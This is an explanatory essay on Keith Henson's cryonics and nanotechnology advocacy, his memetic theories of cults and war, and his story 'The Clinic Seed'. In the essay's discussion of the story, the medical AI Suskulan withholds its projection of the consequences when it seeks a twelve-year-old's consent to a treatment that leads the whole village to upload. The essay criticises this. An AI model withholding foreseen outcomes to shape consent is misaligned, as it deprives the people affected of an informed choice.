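# Keith Henson on memes, evolved minds and AI, and his story "The Clinic Seed"

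## Who is Keith Henson, and why did he turn to nanotechnology, cryonics and uploading?

H. Keith Henson (born 1942) is an American electrical engineer and writer. He co-founded the L5 Society, which campaigned for human settlements in space, and later became an active member of Alcor, an American non-profit that stores people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He has also written for decades about artificial intelligence and about why people adopt ideas, join cults and go to war. In his story "The Clinic Seed – Africa" (2007), a medical AI heals a village, and the villagers then leave physical life for a simulated one. Much of the technology in the story first appeared in columns that Henson wrote for Alcor's magazine around 1990, and the thinking behind those columns started with space colonies.

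### From space colonies to molecular machines

Henson studied electrical engineering at the University of Arizona and designed analogue circuits in Tucson. According to the biographical note in Henson (2007), an employer dismissed him in 1972 for refusing to certify a nuclear power plant module that failed too often to meet the specification. He has worked for himself since then.

Two years later a friend introduced him to the work of Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist. O'Neill wanted to build large rotating habitats at L4 and L5, two points on the Moon's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of and behind the Moon, where an object stays in place without burning fuel. The plan came to include solar power satellites, which would collect sunlight in orbit and send the energy to Earth. Henson and Carolyn Meinel presented a paper on closed, high-yield farming at O'Neill's 1975 conference and founded the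 L5 Society that year to promote the habitats.

The society won its biggest political fight in 1980, over the Moon Treaty. Its members believed the treaty banned private property in space and any alteration of another world's environment, which would have made settlement impossible. They lobbied against it, Henson testified before Congress, and the treaty failed in the Senate. Henson and Arel Lucas, his regular co-author, wrote about the campaign for *Reason* magazine in 1982. The colonies were never built, because getting into orbit cost roughly 300 times more than settlers could have afforded on their own. In 1987 the society merged into what became the National Space Society.

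By then Henson had discovered nanotechnology through a fellow member, Eric Drexler. The two wrote papers for the Princeton space-manufacturing conferences of 1977 and 1979, the first on making massive structures in space out of vapour, the second on shedding heat with a gas that carries solid particles. Both led to patents. Drexler then turned from bulk material to single molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he popularised what people now call molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of machines that place individual molecules to build and repair things. Henson remained interested in space. In the January 1991 issue of *Cryonics*, Alcor's magazine, he mentions that he had just published an article on using nanotechnology to travel to the stars and move galaxies.

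### The argument for cryonics

Cryonics means keeping a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later repair and revival. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle explained in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992) that the basic difficulty is that cooling the body does damage present medicine cannot undo. Hardly anyone disputes that the body stays unchanged once it is in liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C.

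Drexler's machines gave cryonicists a specific proposal for repairing the damage. A damaged cell is a collection of molecules in the wrong places, and a machine that places molecules could put them back if it could work out where they belonged. The machine would need a computer small enough to enter the cell with it. Wowk (1988), in *Cell Repair Technology*, quotes Drexler's estimate that about 1,000 Motorola 68000 processors, a common chip of the time, would fit into the volume of a bacterium. Wowk concluded that such medicine could reverse ageing, severe freezing injury and even the destruction of every tissue outside the brain.

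Anyone who lives until cell repair machines arrive has no need of cryonics. In the November 1990 issue of *Cryonics*, Hank Lederer considered what would happen if the machines came in 2050. Drexler, who was in his thirties in 1990, would have to live past ninety to use them. Lederer saw joining a cryonics organisation as the only other choice for people who die too early. Drexler had already convinced Henson that nanotechnology could make revival work, and Henson signed up with Alcor in 1985.

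In the November 1991 issue of *Cryonics*, Henson made his own estimate of when cell-repair machines would arrive. Drexler had put a replicating assembler, a molecular machine able to build copies of itself, at about a million atoms, and affordable computers could simulate about a thousand. Henson assumed that computing power per dollar would grow a thousandfold every decade, so engineers would be able to simulate a working assembler in about ten years. He allowed no more than five years after that for the first real assembler, and roughly ten years from the simulation to the first cell-repair machines, which gave a date of 2011.

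As of 2026, nobody has built either machine. The arithmetic is based on computing being the bottleneck, but designing an assembler on screen is a different job from making one, and Henson admitted he could only guess at how anyone would make one. The delay is less damaging for a cryonicist than it sounds, since a patient in liquid nitrogen can wait, but the organisation storing the patient has to stay in business for longer.

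### At Alcor

Henson became more active after the Dora Kent affair. In 1987 Alcor removed the head of 83-year-old Dora Kent to freeze it, and the county coroner later alleged that the drugs Alcor had used killed her. Alcor was not charged, but officials searched its premises and took its computers. Henson and fourteen other members sued because the officials had no warrant for the members' electronic mail. Henson reports in the January 1992 issue of *Cryonics* that the county settled for $30,000.

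A second case was about whether Alcor could operate. California's health department refused to issue the papers Alcor needed to take charge of a body. The original plaintiff, a television producer, died during the suit, and the lawyer chose Henson and Merkle to replace him. Henson used freedom-of-information law to get the department's files on cryonics. The department eventually argued that Alcor needed a licence as a "procurement organization", which the department had never created. In October 1990 the judge found for Alcor on all eight issues, according to a gleeful report in *Cryonics*. Alcor then had 181 members signed up for freezing and 16 already frozen.

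These fights made Henson distrust government's ability to control technology. Drexler had argued for controlling the development of nanotechnology, and most of his readers assumed that governments would do it. Henson replied in *Cryonics* by describing how Secret Service agents raided a games publisher and mistook its science-fiction role-playing game for a dangerous manual on breaking into computers. The game required players to acquire items such as an optical-fibre brain implant. If officials could not tell that from reality, he saw no chance of their controlling nanotechnology, and his only hope was the good will of whoever made the breakthrough. Two botched computer seizures are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the idea that safety depends on the builder's intentions matters for his later fiction.

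When Alcor's chief surgeon, Jerry Leaf, died in 1991 and became a patient himself, Henson learned enough surgery to connect several later patients to a bypass machine. He also wrote a column, "Future Tech", based on the premise that nanotechnology would arrive before anyone could be revived, so people who woke up would have nearly complete control over the structure of matter. His ideas for what they might do with it were mostly domestic and often silly. In *Cryonics* he proposed a petrol tree, which would grow from a seed planted by the driveway into a handsome tree that makes fuel, stores it in the trunk and comes with a filler hose. Seventeen years later, in "The Clinic Seed", he wrote about a seed that grows into a hospital.

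### From repairing a brain to recording it

A machine that repairs a brain molecule by molecule must first find out where everything is. The resulting description of the brain can also be used for uploading, which means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer that runs it.

The philosopher Max More spelled out this step in *Cryonics*. He argued that if someone records the structure of a dying brain reliably enough, the person continues to exist as stored information, and later engineers could use it to build a new brain or load it into a suitable computer. More was relying on functionalism, the view that a mind is a pattern of activity that different kinds of hardware can carry. In the same issue, Merkle reduced the technical side to whether a program can model the laws of physics and whether those laws describe how the brain behaves. If both are true, a big enough computer can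 in principle reproduce the behaviour of any brain. He declined to say whether the result would be conscious, or the same person.

Thomas Donaldson, a fellow cryonicist, thought that uploading was a mistake. He argued, among other things, that the brain rewires itself and an ordinary computer does not. Merkle replied that if 10¹² neurons (his figure) were joined through a switching network like a telephone exchange, a signal between any two would pass through about log₂(10¹²) ≈ 40 stages. A machine with fixed wiring would therefore be about 40 times bigger and 40 times slower than one that could rewire itself at will, which would be inconvenient but would not prevent uploading. Donaldson also argued, in the August issue of *Cryonics* (1991), that moving a program to a different machine means rewriting it, and that a simulation built that way "would not be You but a simulated version of You".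 Merkle's calculation does not answer this objection, and cryonicists have not settled it. Contributors to *Cryonics* (2018) were still weighing repair of the original brain against scanning and uploading, partly because some of them doubted that an upload would be the person who had died.

Henson had few such doubts. In his column in *Cryonics* he wrote that a computer with the power of one human brain "can, by definition, contain a human mind", once somebody works out how to read one. But equal processing power does not show that a particular mind will run on the machine, which was Donaldson's complaint. Henson was more interested in the consequences. He asked whether a person would lose human rights if a second copy existed, or if he ran on hardware that could not move. He answered no to both, reasoning in the second case that a quadriplegic is no less human. He expected advanced technology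 to solve most current problems and to bring new ones "of amazing variety and seriousness".

A month later, in the September 1991 issue of *Cryonics*, he described one of them. After watching a total solar eclipse, he wondered what it would take to replay the whole experience, including the sand and the confused seagulls. He put a person's total sensory input at under 100 megabits per second, while optical fibres already carried thousands. Simulating a world well enough to fool its inhabitant would therefore take few resources, and fewer still for people whose minds already ran on hardware. Such a world could include magic or answered prayers. "Will we be able to resist the temptation to move into it?" he asked. He suggested that artificial realities might be more dangerous than "grey goo", the runaway spread of self-copying machines, and that their appeal might explain why intelligent life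 seems rare in the universe. He added that he would love to use an artificial reality to see more eclipses.

### Does a preserved brain still hold the person?

The whole argument depends on the repair machine being able to work out where the molecules belonged. If freezing, or the hours without oxygen before it, has destroyed the structures that hold memory and character, even a perfect repair would produce a healthy brain without the original person. No one has shown that a preserved human brain keeps what revival needs. Times Higher Education's *A very cool way to raise the dead* reports that Alcor concedes it has no chance of reviving its patients with existing technology. Researchers have frozen and thawed rabbit kidneys, but The Sceptical Chymist's *A chilling end* points out that this is far from freezing and reviving a whole rabbit.

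How well a person is preserved depends a good deal on how they die. *Cryonics* describes one patient whose preservation began within seconds of death. The team judged the patient's kidney fit for transplant nearly 48 hours later, though this is evidence only about the kidney. Leaf, who had done much to develop the method, went a long time without blood flow before his colleagues could start.

The strongest evidence on the cryonicists' side concerns the preservation of brain structure. In *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth wrote that as of 2015 there might be a method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, that demonstrably keeps a brain's synaptic connections intact over centuries of storage. A chemical fixative locks the tissue in place before it is cooled. Hayworth thought this should end the charge that preserved brains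 are mush, but it is not evidence about people whom cryonics organisations froze by other means. It is also very hard to imagine reviving fixed tissue directly, so the method suits scanning and uploading better than repair, which raises Donaldson's question again. Whether a map of the connections is enough to recover a mind remains open. As of 2026 nobody has revived a preserved person or run a human mind from a scan, although Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have each taken in about 200 people, according to Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024).

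Cryonicists reply that the critics are applying the wrong test. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle argues that a person is truly dead only when no technology could ever recover the information in the brain, and that cryonics fails only if this happens before the necessary technology arrives. Dementia, a week's delay in finding the body, or the collapse of the cryonics organisation could cause that loss. On favourable assumptions, he puts the odds of success at 85% or higher. A contributor to *Cryonics* (2016) adds that scientists who demand proof are confusing cryonics with suspended animation, from which a person could be woken today.

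The reply is right that failure to wake anyone today does not refute cryonics, since cryonicists don't claim that this is possible yet. But they do claim that the information survives in preserved tissue, and researchers can investigate that now, without waiting for nanotechnology. Merkle's 85% depends on the assumption that they would find it.

### The extropians, SL4 and the novel

The extropians, a transhumanist movement that began in the late 1980s, were a natural audience for Henson's ideas. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. In the March 1991 issue of *Cryonics*, More, who helped found the movement, wrote of an "extropic" process by which life pushes back entropy, and he called the pursuit of immortality a moral duty. Henson's column in the same issue is about self-cleaning carpets. Henson posted to the extropians'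 mailing list, where people discussed AI, life extension and uploading. He also posted to SL4, a list that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in the early 2000s, which concentrated on AI and the singularity, a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes change too fast for people to foresee or follow.

From 2007 he returned to an older interest, solar power satellites, and worked on their cost and engineering. By then he had been in a long conflict with the Church of Scientology. He had posted pages of its unpublished texts online as evidence of what he called medical fraud, and a court held him liable for copyright infringement. A California jury later convicted him of interfering with a religion, a misdemeanour. He went to Canada instead of serving the sentence, and spent part of 2007 in jail after his return. According to the note in Henson, he began a novel set after the singularity "while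 hiding out from the Scientology cult", and "The Clinic Seed" is one of its chapters.

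## How did Henson explain cults, war and the spread of ideas?

Henson had been writing about cults for about ten years before his conflict with Scientology. His explanation started from the meme, a unit of culture that spreads when one person copies it from another, such as an idea, habit or belief. Richard Dawkins coined the word in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a cultural counterpart to "gene". His examples include tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots. Henson's co-author Arel Lucas proposed the name "memetics" for the study of how memes spread, compete and affect the people who carry them.

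Henson published "Memetics and the Modular Mind" in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in August 1987, and followed it with *Memes, Meta-Memes and Politics* (1988). He hoped memetics would change how people saw politics and religion, much as germ theory changed how doctors saw epidemics.

### The Druids of Arizona

His favourite example of how an idea spreads was a prank of his own. In 1960 the University of Arizona asked students to put their religion on a punch card at registration. Henson suspected that the cards would end up with the local churches, so he wrote "MYOB", for "mind your own business", and the next semester he wrote "Druid". His friends copied him, and other students copied them. Variants appeared, including Reformed, Orthodox and Zen Druids. According to Henson, about 20% of the student body claimed to be some sort of Druid by the late 1960s. In the early 1970s the administration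 dropped the question for four years. By the end of that time most of the students who knew the joke had left, and it died out.

The 20% figure comes from what Henson calls his spies in the administration, so it is weak evidence. The ending is more informative. By Henson's account, new students didn't start writing "Druid" again when the question returned to the form, which suggests that earlier students had learned the answer from each other rather than thinking of it independently.

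Most memes are useful to the people who carry them, like knowing how to make shoes or that cars make streets dangerous. Others spread even though they harm their carriers. The Shakers, for example, were a Christian sect that forbade sex and nearly died out. Henson explained that a belief can spread from parents to children or from one adult to another. Hutterite beliefs spread from parents to children, so they do well when believers have large families. A belief that spreads between adults can do well even if its carriers have no children, because childless people have more time to recruit.

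In 1985 Henson coined the word "memeoid" for people whom a meme has taken over "to the extent that their own survival becomes inconsequential". Dawkins cites the word in the notes to the 1989 edition of his book. Henson's main example was the Peoples Temple, whose leader, Jim Jones, took his followers to the jungle of Guyana. More than 900 people died there in 1978, most of them by poison. Henson thought that Jones and his followers had passed ideas back and forth with little outside correction, and that the ideas got stranger each time.

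### How a modular mind lets a meme in

Henson's first explanation of why people accept beliefs that could kill them drew on the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a large collection of simple parts, or "agents", none of them conscious alone. Henson treated a meme as a recipe for building some of these agents. For example, the belief that walking under ladders brings bad luck has taken hold once agents built from it change how a person behaves near ladders. This can happen without the rest of the mind examining the belief first.

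The module that mattered most to Henson was the "inference engine", which finds explanations for things. His evidence was an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right, and asked the patient to pick matching pictures. The right hand pointed to a chicken and the left to a shovel. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the snow, but when asked about the shovel, the patient replied at once that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

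Henson concluded that this module produces explanations whether or not it has enough information, and that it cannot signal to the conscious self that an explanation is a guess. He also thought that the same module judges the plausibility of other people's ideas. His theory of belief depends on this second claim, but the experiment does not test it, because the patient was explaining what his own hand had done and nobody had tried to persuade him of anything.

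People have some protection. Many reject any idea they did not meet before puberty. They also have memes for judging other memes, such as logic and the scientific method, which Henson called meta-memes. (A memetic lexicon on the Principia Cybernetica Web, which lists Henson among its sources, uses "meta-meme" for the idea of memes itself.) The meta-meme of religious tolerance puzzled him, because a belief that makes room for its rivals ought to lose to one that does not. He suggested that trade encouraged tolerance, because a society that wants merchants' goods has to put up with their obnoxious customs. He called this speculation and proposed testing it by rating many societies for trade and for tolerance and looking for a correlation.

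Memetics has had the most trouble with testing. In a 2008 reader discussion on the blog Schneier on Security, Carlo Graziani responded to a paper on war that is evidently Henson's, although he spells the name "Hanson". He asked whether anyone could isolate a meme or use the concept to predict anything. Another reader replied that biologists don't agree on an exact definition of a gene either, and a third that genetics made progress for decades before anyone knew what a gene physically was. Graziani answered that the concept of a gene, however vague, leads to strong predictions. I think he has the better argument, though the first geneticists also had an advantage that Henson lacked, because they could count the peas they studied. There is no agreed way to tell where one meme stops and the next begins, so nobody can count the memes in a religion.

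Memetics has a better defence against another complaint, that people change ideas too much when passing them on for the comparison with genes to work. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Francisco Gil-White argues that a Darwinian study of culture does not require perfect copying, and he faults both supporters and critics of memetics for assuming that it does.

### Cults and the reward for attention

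Henson admitted that it is circular to say catchy memes are common because they are catchy. To fill this gap in his theory, he needed to know what in human evolution had left people open to memes that harm them, and he was stuck on this for years.

In the 1990s, Henson found an answer in evolutionary psychology, which studies mental traits as products of natural selection. Most of that selection happened in the small hunter-gatherer bands in which people lived for nearly all of their history. A trait that helped people in such a band have surviving children may be useless or harmful in a city.

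Henson (1996) applied this to status in an essay he later developed into the paper *Sex, Drugs, and Cults* (2002). Suppose a hunter brings in the first meat his band has seen for six weeks. Everyone pays attention to him, which is a sign of rising status. His brain releases chemicals that feel good, so he goes hunting again. His children eat better, more of them survive, and they inherit his taste for attention. Henson called this the action-attention-reward mechanism and thought it might be behind virtually everything people do.

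Drugs trigger the reward directly, without any hunting or attention. Henson argued that cults trigger it with attention unrelated to a person's real standing. His examples were "love bombing", in which members of the Unification Church (the "Moonies") shower a newcomer with affection, and Scientology's "auditing", in which one person concentrates on another for long sessions. This would explain why both cult members and addicts empty their bank accounts, neglect their children and lose interest in everything else.

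The economist Robin Hanson (1996) thought this was the one idea with real content in the essay, and asked why harmless institutions don't use attention too if it works so well. Henson replied that attention is expensive because it takes up another person's time, and that telemarketing and some advertising are attempts to fake it cheaply. Anders Sandberg, another member of the mailing list, said that harmless groups do use it, and that his psychology professor had done so with almost chilling success. Henson called this an excellent example and added that everyone posting to the list, himself included, was there for the attention.

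If churches, professors and mailing lists all rely on the same reward, as Henson concedes, the reward cannot explain why a few groups ruin their members and most do not. The essay reports no measurements of brain chemistry in cult members, so its comparison with drugs is based on how people behave. Russell Bradshaw (2020), in *Why We Can't Eliminate Cults, and How We Are Drawn In*, also starts from evolution but focuses on the needs for belonging and meaning. He adds that leaders with psychopathic or narcissistic personalities exploit those needs, which gives his account a way to distinguish cults from harmless groups.

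### Capture-bonding

Henson's other example of a Stone Age trait that affects modern life was capture-bonding, his name for a proposed evolved tendency of captives to become attached to their captors. The archived Wikipedia article *Capture-bonding* reports that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had the idea in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and that Henson reached it independently about 15 years later.

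In many tribal societies, raiders killed the men of a defeated group and carried off the women. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon found that 17% of women in lowland villages of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people, had been abducted, compared with 11.7% in the highlands. Henson argued that selection favored captives who could give up old attachments and form new ones. A captive who fought on was likely to die, while one who did so could live and have children, who would inherit whatever had made the change easier for her. He added that the change should not happen too fast, since relatives might still rescue her, or so slowly that her captors lost patience.

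He used the trait to explain why Patty Hearst, an heiress kidnapped in 1974, joined her kidnappers. He also used it to explain Stockholm syndrome, the supposed attachment of hostages to their captors. He then extended it to people who stay with partners who beat them, military basic training, fraternity hazing and the appeal of sadomasochism.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. Psychologists generally consider the evidence for Stockholm syndrome weak or non-existent, and popular accounts of the 1973 bank robbery that gave it its name are partly invented. The abduction figures are better evidence, but they show only that captivity was common enough for selection to act on how captives behaved. A woman who cooperates because she realizes that resistance means death will survive just as well as one who grows fond of her captors, and nothing in the argument shows which of the two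 responses selection would have produced. Graziani asked which genes were involved. The best reply he got was that nobody can switch off human genes to find out. That is fair, but it leaves capture-bonding a plausible explanation rather than an established one.

### From scarcity to war

Henson's theory of war also involves women captured in raids. He called it the "most depressing work I have ever done" and published it in 2006 as "Evolutionary Psychology, Memes and the Origin of War" in *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal that many scholars avoid because of its long record of publishing racial pseudoscience. The paper is about a trait that he attributes to all humans, so the journal's history does not refute it. But publication there is not evidence that specialists found the argument sound.

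The abstract, which the blogger coolbert (2016) reprints, describes a chain of causes:

1. A population grows until it approaches the limit of its resources.
2. People come to expect hard times, or what Henson calls "looming privation".
3. The expectation flips an evolved behavioural switch.
4. With the switch on, people pass on memes that they would otherwise ignore, especially hostile ones about the neighbours.
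5. Those memes bring enough people to the same state of mind at the same time for the group to attack.

In *Evolutionary origin of wars*, posted to the SL4 mailing list on 27 March 2004, Henson explained why a switch was necessary. In good years a man's genes do best if he stays at home and raises children, so people are normally sensible about danger. When food is about to run out, fighting may become better for his genes even though it is still a terrible risk for him, and he will not do it unless he stops thinking clearly. Henson thought this was why groups that start wars are so often deluded about their chances.

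Henson thought that actual starvation is not required, because people judge their prospects against what they are used to. In the same way, warm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and hot to one that has been in cold. He cited the social scientist James Davies, who found that revolutions tend to follow a period of improvement that ends in a short, sharp reversal.

For the modern world, he replaced game and berries with income per head. He predicted that war becomes likely where population grows faster than the economy, because income per head falls, and that hostility dies down where the economy grows faster. His example was Northern Ireland. He thought the Irish economy had outgrown the population and that this had reduced the "gain" on hostile memes. Gain is an engineering term for how much a signal is multiplied each time it goes round a circuit. For example, after 20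 rounds, a message with a gain of 1.1 becomes almost seven times as strong, while one with a gain of 0.9 falls to about an eighth of its original strength.

### Does attacking pay?

The model holds only if attacking left more copies of a person's genes than sitting out the famine. The biologist William Hamilton introduced the measure used here, inclusive fitness. It counts the copies carried by relatives as well as by the person's own children. A warrior who died left copies in his daughters and nieces. If the victors took the girls and had children with them, those copies were passed on in the enemy's tribe.

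A sceptic on SL4 asked for a mathematical model, and Henson (2004) gave one in August. Two tribes of equal size share an area, and food becomes so scarce that only 75% of the people can survive. If neither tribe attacks, each loses a quarter of its members. If one attacks, surprise gives it a 60% chance of winning. The winners lose nobody, kill the losing men and take in the women, so half of the losing tribe survives.

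Henson did not write out the comparison between attacking and starving, but it follows from his numbers. The attacker can expect to keep

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%

of its gene copies, against 75% if it starves. The tribe that waits for the attack can expect 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. The attacker therefore gains exactly what its neighbour loses, and at even odds each tribe would expect 75%, no better than famine.

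The result depends on the survival of the captured women. If *f* is the share of the losing tribe's gene copies that survives, attacking beats starving only when 0.6 + 0.4*f* is more than 0.75, so *f* has to be above 37.5%. Henson assumed 50%. Russell Wallace (2006), in *Human Machinations*, a reply to a draft of the war paper, objected that victors often spared only the virgin girls, as in the Old Testament, or nobody at all. If nobody survives, attacking keeps only 60% of the tribe's gene copies, compared with 75% for starving. The calculation also assumes that the winners lose nobody. If they lose more than about 8% of their own people, attacking no longer has an advantage.

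Henson's own calculation tracked the share of "attack" genes in the population. He mistakenly wrote 0.27 where his figures give 0.227, so he had the share rising to 62% when two warlike tribes meet. It actually rises from 57.5% to 57.7%. He made a better argument in a remark, but did not work out the numbers. Famine kills a quarter of the women and war, in his example, kills none, so when food returns there are a third more mothers after a war than after a famine. By that measure, fighting is the better choice even when the odds of winning are even, although this argument depends even more on the victors sparing the women.

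The sceptic had also suggested that war might be a trap in which each tribe attacks because the other might attack, although both would do better to cooperate. Henson could not see what cooperation would look like for people with stone tools and no birth control. He is right within his example, since 75% of the people survive whatever they do.

### The evidence on war

This arithmetic matters only if war was common for a very long time. Henson thought war probably goes back to the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, because Jane Goodall had observed chimpanzees wiping out a neighbouring group. *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1988) also argues that fighting in coalitions evolved because it helped participants have more offspring. This only partly supports Henson, because the paper explains war by what the attackers stand to gain, and a well-fed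 tribe can also want more land or more wives. Wallace recalled a study of a tribal people in which the richer groups did more of the raiding, perhaps because a man's family could survive without him. If that is generally true, wealth makes raiding more likely, which is the opposite of how Henson thought the switch worked.

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson, in *Born to Live*, accepts that chimpanzees have sometimes made war, but questions whether they or humans have an inherited tendency to do so. In *Pinker's List* (2013), he also disputes that deadly fighting between groups was common enough in prehistory to shape human psychology. Other researchers point to widespread archaeological evidence of war among hunter-gatherers, and to the finding that chimpanzees kill at similar rates whether or not humans have disturbed them. The dispute is unresolved, and even those who think war is ancient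 mostly attribute it to several traits working together, whereas Henson attributes it to a single switch.

Another explanation needs no switch. The anthropologist Margaret Mead held that war is a cultural invention. Scientific American's *Margaret Mead's war theory kicks butt of neo-Darwinian and Malthusian models* defends her view by arguing that war is contagious: once one group in a region takes it up, the others must follow or die, and some attack first out of fear. War would then be a habit that spreads from group to group, which is a meme by Henson's own definition. His 1988 theory could have explained it without the genes he added later.

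His forecast for modern states is the weakest part of his theory. Wallace pointed out that Rome was rich when it destroyed Carthage, that Spain was rich when it sent the Armada and that Germany's economy was booming in 1914. He also argued that the rulers who decide on wars are the people a downturn hurts least. He agreed that growth had helped in Ireland but suspected that ideas had mattered more. When someone on SL4 raised a similar point about empires, Henson replied that a Stone Age mechanism need not work well in the modern world and that gloomy expectations were enough to trigger it. The second claim makes the theory hard to refute, since a historian can find gloomy expectations before almost any war.

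Greece is a fairer test because it fits the pattern Henson described. After years of growth, its economy shrank by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013. A violent anti-immigrant party entered parliament, which is consistent with the fourth step of his chain, but Greece did not attack another country.

Henson held to the principle. In 2009 he wrote on the extropians' list that people who fought when it was bad for their genes "did not (statistically) become" our ancestors. In *Really? and EP* (2009), a list member called BillK replied to him with a model by Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman of Stanford University, in which tribal war favours belligerence and bravery because the winners take territory and women. The model supports Henson on the Stone Age, but Lehmann did not think it helped anyone understand wars between states.

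## What happens in "The Clinic Seed", and is its outcome good?

Henson published "The Clinic Seed – Africa" a year after his paper on war, in the second-quarter 2007 issue of *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (Woolf, Rothblatt and Henson, 2007). It was the only fiction in the issue, which had two other contributors. The neuroscientist Nancy Woolf wrote about using nanotechnology to cure mental illness and criminality. Martine Rothblatt, a medical ethicist and the journal's editor, proposed an ethical system in which nobody may act on other people without asking them first. Terasem, the organisation that publishes the journal, announced the story as part of "Standard Gauge", a book Henson planned to put on his website. The story is evidently the second chapter, since links at the end lead to chapters one and three.

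### From a seed to an empty village

The story takes place among the Tamberma, a people of northern Togo and Benin who live in fortified compounds called tatas. Two men, Lothar and Mabo, give one village a clinic seed, a 240-kilogram package of nanomachines that grows into a clinic run by an AI. In exchange they receive a fetish, a sacred object made from a monkey skull. They tell the elders to wait a week, hang another fetish over the door and send in the sickest first. The men play roles and swap hair colours between villages, and as they drive off they laugh that the elders think they got the better of the two men.

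Once the seed has water, it grows a stalk that opens into a black solar collector. By noon on the first day the collector is six metres across and supplies 40 kilowatts. That figure is a little too high, since full sunlight carries about one kilowatt per square metre and a disc that wide could collect at most 28. The seed takes carbon from the air, turns it into sheets of diamond and builds 10,000 cubic metres of rooms under the village, which rises by a metre in five days. The AI names itself Suskulan and takes the form of an old male spirit, because its database suggests that the Tamberma will accept that best.

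Suskulan's first patient is K'rekou, a five-year-old with a painful tumour caused by a parasitic worm. The boy touched a sticky patch on the seed before it woke up, and Suskulan has sequenced the DNA he left there. Idle computers on the network have used the sequence to simulate his growth from an embryo to his present age, which shows what his body ought to be like. Nanomachines enter through his skin and lungs, put him to sleep and reduce the differences between his actual body and the simulated one. The repairs give off heat, so Suskulan replaces the boy's blood with a solution just above freezing until they are finished. By noon K'rekou wants to go and play.

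Over the next five months everyone in the village comes in for treatment, and the oldest leave slightly younger. Then the spring dries up and the crops fail. Under Henson's theory of war, people who expect to go hungry start listening to hostile rumours about their neighbours, but these villagers can go to the clinic and have their body fat restored. The rains return with a record flood, which the village survives only because Suskulan has raised the ground. One villager dies in all this time, a boy who was alone and far from home.

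By December 2042, Lothar, Mabo and thousands of other teams have planted almost a million clinics across Africa, one for every 350 people, which implies a population of about 350 million. Africa had well over 900 million people when Henson was writing, so some catastrophe has evidently killed most of the people on the continent, which he calls "ravaged", before the clinics arrive. The Foundation, which organises the planting, wants every human group on Earth to have a clinic before the end of 2044.

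In May 2043 Suskulan receives a major upgrade. Its first serious case afterwards is Zaba, a twelve-year-old girl. She was shot while working in a garden, and the bullet shattered a vertebra and cut her spinal cord. Thirty metres underground, Suskulan cools her body almost to freezing so that the repair machines can work quickly without overheating it. Other nanomachines map all the connections in her brain and run her mind while the brain is too cold to work.

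The repair takes nine days, but Zaba's mind runs ten times faster than normal, so for her it lasts about 90. Suskulan writes new memories directly into her brain. She learns to read her own language in a few hours, speaks fluent English by day 15 and has the equivalent of an eighth-grade education by day 30. By day 60 she roughly understands the physics and chemistry behind nanotechnology. Suskulan could run her mind even faster, but he does not want her to get too far out of step with her family. Her parents visit every day and hold the hand of a copy of her body, which is made of utility fog, a cloud of tiny machines that can change shape.

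When the repair is done, Zaba's brain takes over again from the machines and she walks out with no sign of the wound. She keeps an interface, a set of nanomachines in her brain that lets her talk to Suskulan silently. Over the next month the other children between 5 and 15 get interfaces too.

By December 2045 few people in the village still live in physical bodies. The others have moved to the spirit world, the simulation where uploaded people live. Zaba has visited the last few families in person and returned to the spirit world, and Henson writes that she was "not inclined to leave it again". In May 2046, a few months after the last family has gone, Suskulan calls the elders together. Some of them now live in simulated palaces with dozens of simulated servants and companions. He tells them that the leopard that urinated on the planters' Land Rover years earlier has been exploring the empty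 village, and asks if it may sleep in one of the houses. They agree once he promises to chase it out whenever anyone comes to visit, and the leopard lives there for the rest of its life.

### How Henson designed Suskulan

Suskulan's makers gave him a personality with carefully selected human traits. He can be happy and even smug, for example when the network assigns him a unique address. He makes up his name from "Susan", who led the team that designed his psychology, and "skull", after the fetish that paid for him. He wants the good opinion of his peers, who include humans and other clinics. When he reports that he has cured K'rekou, both congratulate him. He also has "a few unhuman limits", which Henson doesn't list.

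He sends another report after healing Zaba, this time "strictly factual", and nobody replies. Henson suggests there may be a lot of reports that day. That makes sense if other clinics have had the same upgrade and are treating patients like Zaba.

The elders own Suskulan, but it is less clear who controls him. In 2046 he reminds them that the clinic is their property because they exchanged a valuable fetish for it, which makes them a bit uncomfortable. But his updates come from "home", a distant office where he registers on his first day. The 2043 upgrade, which lets him run a human mind outside its brain, comes from home, and the elders have no part in the decision. They own Suskulan roughly as people own a phone whose manufacturer decides what it will do next year. Suskulan knows the reason for the upgrade, which Henson calls "unstated (though obvious)", but does not explain it to Zaba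 when he asks for her consent.

### What the villagers agreed to

Zaba's decision comes closest to informed consent. She asks how the healing spirits work, and Suskulan replies that her language has no words for it, so she would first have to learn to read and learn another language. She asks him to teach her. He pauses to project what would happen, then warns her that it will change her and everyone else in the village "in ways you cannot foresee and may not like". He offers to let her sleep through the treatment instead and asks whether she is sure, and she says she is.

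He does more than many real doctors: he gives a warning, offers a safe alternative and checks that she means it. But he has just worked out what is likely to happen and does not tell her, which is partly why she can't foresee it. She is twelve, has been awake for only a few hours, and is deciding for the whole village. She woke up calm because the nanomachines in her brain were acting as tranquillisers, and Henson does not mention the effect wearing off.

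Henson then writes that Zaba's answer decided the village's fate, but that something like it had been ordained since the planters made their trade, before that since the Foundation organised the distribution, and so on back to the first stone tools. If the outcome was inevitable, nobody is to blame for it. The plot does not support that inevitability, because the Foundation could have sent the clinics without the upgrade, and Suskulan could have healed Zaba while she slept.

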